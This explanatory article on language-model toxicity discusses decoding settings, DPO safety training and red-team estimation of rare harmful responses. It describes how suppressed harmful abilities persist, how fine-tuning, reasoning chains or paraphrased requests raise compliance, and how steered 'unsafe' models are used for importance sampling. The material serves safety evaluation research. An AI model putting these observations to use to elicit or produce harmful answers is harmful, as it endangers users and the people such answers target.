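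The measured effect was much smaller than in this example. Average toxicity fell from 0.492 at k = 10 to 0.480 at k = 20 and 0.470 at k = 40, a drop of about 4%. This is weak evidence on its own, because the toxicity of the stories also fell by 3% over the same range. Repetition may have contributed to both drops, since the diversity score on toxic prompts rose from 62 to 73 as k grew. The contrast is clearer across all the values of k tested, where a larger k made the stories more toxic and the continuations of toxic prompts less toxic. The effect may also be small because a prompt has most influence on the first few words, while Perspective scored up to 200 tokens.

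Beam search made the continuations much more toxic, especially when it kept many partial continuations. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because beam search looks for the most probable text as a whole. It picks likely tokens more often than sampling does, and each one makes similar tokens more likely later. If the most likely first word is an insult, beam search tends to choose it and continue with similar words.

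Even after these prompts, some of GPT-2's top-ranked tokens were civil. Re-ranking the ten most likely tokens cut average toxicity from 0.492 to 0.261, and re-ranking the top twenty cut it from 0.480 to 0.237. Both reduced scores are well above the 0.13 to 0.14 that the same method reached on the story prompts.

### Newer base models at a low temperature

A very low temperature almost eliminates the tail's influence. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so a token half as likely as the most probable one becomes about a thousandth as likely. Any remaining toxicity must come from the most probable tokens.

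Saglam and Kalogerias used this temperature to measure the toxicity of four base models before testing their own detoxification method. Each model continued every prompt three times, for 20 tokens each time. One set of prompts was the "challenging" part of *RealToxicityPrompts*, 1,199 prompts that had led older models to produce extremely toxic text. Another was BOLD, 23,679 ordinary sentence openings from a test of bias.

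| Base model | Average toxicity, challenging prompts | Challenging prompts with a toxic text in 3 | Average toxicity, BOLD | BOLD prompts with a toxic text in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.495 | 63.9% | 0.042 | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.475 | 61.7% | 0.032 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.458 | 58.8% | 0.035 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.278 | 29.5% | 0.024 | 0.0% |

Gehman and colleagues chose the challenging prompts in a way that guarantees a toxic continuation is possible, but not that it is the most likely one. However, three of these four models produced toxic text for about six in ten prompts even when they were limited almost entirely to their most probable tokens.

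Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are years newer than GPT-2 but were hardly less toxic on these prompts. Qwen3 was less toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias say that none of the four had gone through safety training, so the difference probably has another cause, perhaps the text Qwen3 was trained on.

On ordinary prompts, all four models almost never produced toxic text at this temperature. This fits the claim that the head is mostly civil in civil contexts. Without the same measurement at a temperature of 1, however, it's unclear how much toxicity the tail would add.

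Low temperatures can also defeat methods that re-weight tokens. Saglam and Kalogerias tested SASA, the steering method of Ko and colleagues, on GPT-2 Large with the challenging prompts. At a temperature of 1, SASA cut the average maximum toxicity over 25 texts from 0.912 to 0.448. At 0.1, it cut the average maximum over three texts only from 0.591 to 0.579. They attribute the smaller drop to a distribution so peaked that SASA's adjustments barely move any probability away from the toxic continuation.

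### What safety training does to the distribution

A common way to train a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, is direct preference optimization, or DPO. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the model in training, $y^+$ the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one, DPO minimises the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

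Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the original model holds the new one back. The loss falls when the new model raises the preferred reply's probability, relative to the original, by a larger factor than the rejected one's. In the ideal case, training ends with

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ measures how much raters like reply $y$.

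Strong preferences therefore sharpen the distribution. Suppose the original model gives two replies probabilities of 60% and 40%, and raters prefer the first by $2\beta$. After training, the first reply's probability rises to 92%. The second's falls to 8%, so the model can still produce it.

The same thing happens to single tokens. In the eight-token example, "moron" had a probability of 2% after "My neighbour is a". If safety training lowers its score by 5, the model draws it about once in 7,300 tries. But the score still depends on the preceding text, so a sufficiently hostile or manipulative prompt can raise its probability again. An angry context that added 3 to the score raised the probability to 29% in the base model, and a context would have to add 8 to reach 29% in the trained model.

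Lee and colleagues examined this process in 2024 by applying DPO to GPT-2 Medium. For each prompt, a sentence from Wikipedia, the preferred reply was GPT-2's greedy continuation, and the rejected one came from a version they had steered towards toxicity. They prepared 24,576 pairs, and training levelled off after about 6,000. On the 1,199 challenging prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3, so the model lost little of its general ability.

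Swear words did not vanish from the top of the ranking. Lee and colleagues list the five most likely next tokens before and after training:

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Holy" | shit, crap, cow, hell, fuck | cow, crap, Grail, shit, smokes |
| "You are such a piece of" | shit, work, trash, garbage, ass | work, art, shit, trash, cake |
| "So I'm starting to think she's full of" | shit, it, crap, herself, something | it, herself, shit, surprises, crap |

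Greedy decoding now gives a civil word in all three cases. The word "shit" moved from first place to third or fourth, so top-k sampling can still draw it at any k above 3. These are extreme cases, because Lee and colleagues chose prompts that GPT-2 had originally completed with a swear word. But they show that training can make a toxic token less likely without pushing it into the tail.

DPO training hardly changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues found that the components that promote swearing were still there after training, but the model activated them less. When they reactivated these components, the toxic behaviour came back. They concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

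*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) corrected part of this account. The researchers copied the activity of the toxic neurons from each trained model into its original version and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction must come from changes elsewhere in the network. The result doesn't imply that the trained models have lost the ability to produce toxic text.

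*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) studies a related ability, helping with dangerous requests. When the researchers deleted a small set of weights, models gave far fewer harmful answers and lost little of their other abilities. The weights they identified using one kind of harm also mattered for other kinds. They could separate harmful from harmless abilities this way mainly in safety-trained models, so safety training does seem to reorganise what a model has learned. But the ability to give harmful answers was still in those weights until the researchers deleted them.

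Ordinary further training can also bring harmful answers back. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that Llama and Mistral models complied with more unsafe requests after training on general questions and answers from which earlier researchers had removed the safety-related items. Compliance rose far less when a Llama model was trained on its own answers to the same questions. Apparently, training on new material weakens the suppression of harmful answers even when the material is harmless.

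### Decoding settings in safety-trained models

If the toxic output of a safety-trained model came mostly from its tail, greedy decoding should prevent it. *DecodingTrust* (2023) compares greedy decoding with full sampling in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using about 1,200 of the most toxic prompts and four templates for presenting them. The table gives the toxicity scores.

| Template | GPT-3.5, greedy | GPT-3.5, full sampling | GPT-4, greedy | GPT-4, full sampling |
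|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Greedy decoding produced slightly more toxic text than sampling in six of the eight comparisons, but their toxicity scores never differed by more than 0.03. Changing the template had a much larger effect, moving GPT-4's score from 0.17 to 0.88. In these tests, the wording around a prompt largely determined whether the most likely reply was toxic.

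However, extreme replies can become more common even when average toxicity barely changes. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports no clear relationship between temperature and toxicity, but also that high temperatures made very toxic replies more likely. Both can be true if a higher temperature makes toxicity vary more from reply to reply while the average stays similar.

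More recent studies mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. A calm, polite answer to such a request counts as harmful even if it contains no toxic token. The effect of temperature on these answers varies between models:

- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found the increase at a higher temperature only in its Llama-based models. Those runs also used min-p with a base of 0.1, so the increase can't have come from the far tail.
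- *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports more harmful answers at higher temperatures in most of the models it covers. One of the most sensitive was Qwen2.5-32B, but its rate rose only from 87.4% with greedy decoding to 90.1% at a temperature of 1. Nearly all of its harmful answers thus needed no randomness.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, varied temperature, top-p and top-k in two small models after giving them extra safety training. Harmful answers generally became more common as each setting allowed more randomness, but top-p and top-k had a milder effect than temperature.

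One likely reason for the last result is that temperature changes the relative odds of all tokens, including those that begin a refusal or an answer, while loosening a cut-off only adds tokens that were already unlikely.

The text a model writes before its answer can matter much more than any of these settings. Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, without their extra training, on a standard set of harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 3.1% of them when it answered directly and to 70.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning becomes part of the context, and a harmful answer is often the likely one in that context.

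Most developers already recommend sampling settings that remove much of the tail. These results suggest that stricter settings would prevent some harmful answers in some models, but few of the harmful answers that a prompt makes likely.

### Unlikely words and unlikely responses

The tail argument is about unlikely tokens, but a whole response can be very unlikely even when each of its tokens is fairly likely. Suppose a harmful answer depends on ten choices between two tokens, and the one that leads towards harm has a probability of 40% each time. The chance of drawing all ten is

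$$0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$$

or about one in 10,000. Top-p at 0.9 keeps both tokens at every step, so it leaves this probability unchanged. Greedy decoding picks the other token each time and never produces the answer.

An equally rare answer might instead depend on a single unlikely token. A model might refuse almost every time but begin with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts, after which every further step towards a harmful answer is nearly certain. Top-p would then prevent the whole answer by removing "Sure". Of the two answers, a cut-off prevents only the one whose improbability is concentrated in one step.

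Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare responses of this kind. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. An automated judge rated the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
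|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of these models differ greatly in how often they give harmful answers under repeated sampling, but all four look almost perfectly safe when tested with one greedy answer per request.

Errors by the judge could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge erred less often than that. If all of Olmo 3's flagged answers were mistakes, and mistakes were equally likely for all requests, the error rate would be about one in 50,000. The same rate in the other models would explain 18 percentage points of their results, which is most of Phi-4's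 but only a quarter of Llama 3.1's. But the judge may err more often on some models' writing than on others'.

### Estimating the chance of a rare harmful response

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation and may still miss a response whose probability is one in a million. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They create an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, sample from it, and correct for how much more likely each answer is than under the original model.

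Let $p(x)$ be the original model's probability of response $x$ and $q(x)$ the unsafe version's. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge rates the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful response from the original model is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The right side is an average over responses from the unsafe version, each weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$. With $k$ sampled responses, the estimate is therefore

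$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

For example, suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of them is 2,000 times as likely as under the original model. Out of 500 samples, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then $100/2{,}000/500$, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

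In practice the weights vary, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unreliable. The unsafe version should therefore stay as close to the original as possible while still producing harmful answers. Angell and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of the average difference while the model writes. This steers it towards harmful answers.
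2. At each step they blend the steered model's next-token distribution with the original's, so that every response the original could write remains possible.
3. After a certain number of tokens they switch back to the original model. From then on the two probabilities are equal, so only the opening affects the weight.

They choose the strength of the steering, the blend and the switching point automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

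With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested it on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and needed about 5% as many samples as the ordinary method.

The smallest estimates are harder to verify. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison doesn't cover the rarest cases. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which means you would have to sample about 200 billion responses on average to see one harmful answer.

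Rare responses matter because people send language models billions of queries a day. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That produces one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days. Most real queries are harmless, but if a service receives two billion queries a day, and one in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, it will still produce about 200 harmful answers a day. A safety test that asks each question once would almost certainly miss them.

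Small changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases were not meant to defeat safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but when the researchers sampled directly from the models, the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer attempts.

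A low estimate for one wording therefore says little about how a model will behave once people phrase the request in their own ways. To predict that, Angell and colleagues look at how the risk varies across many queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose risk is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For instance, if 1% of queries have a risk above 10%, a random sample of 300 queries has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both groups. Predicting the risk of new requests would be harder.

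The method requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can use it on open models but not on most commercial ones. The same calculation would work for toxic language if a toxicity classifier replaced the judge. Researchers could also record the rank of each token in the harmful responses to count how many of those responses a cut-off would prevent.
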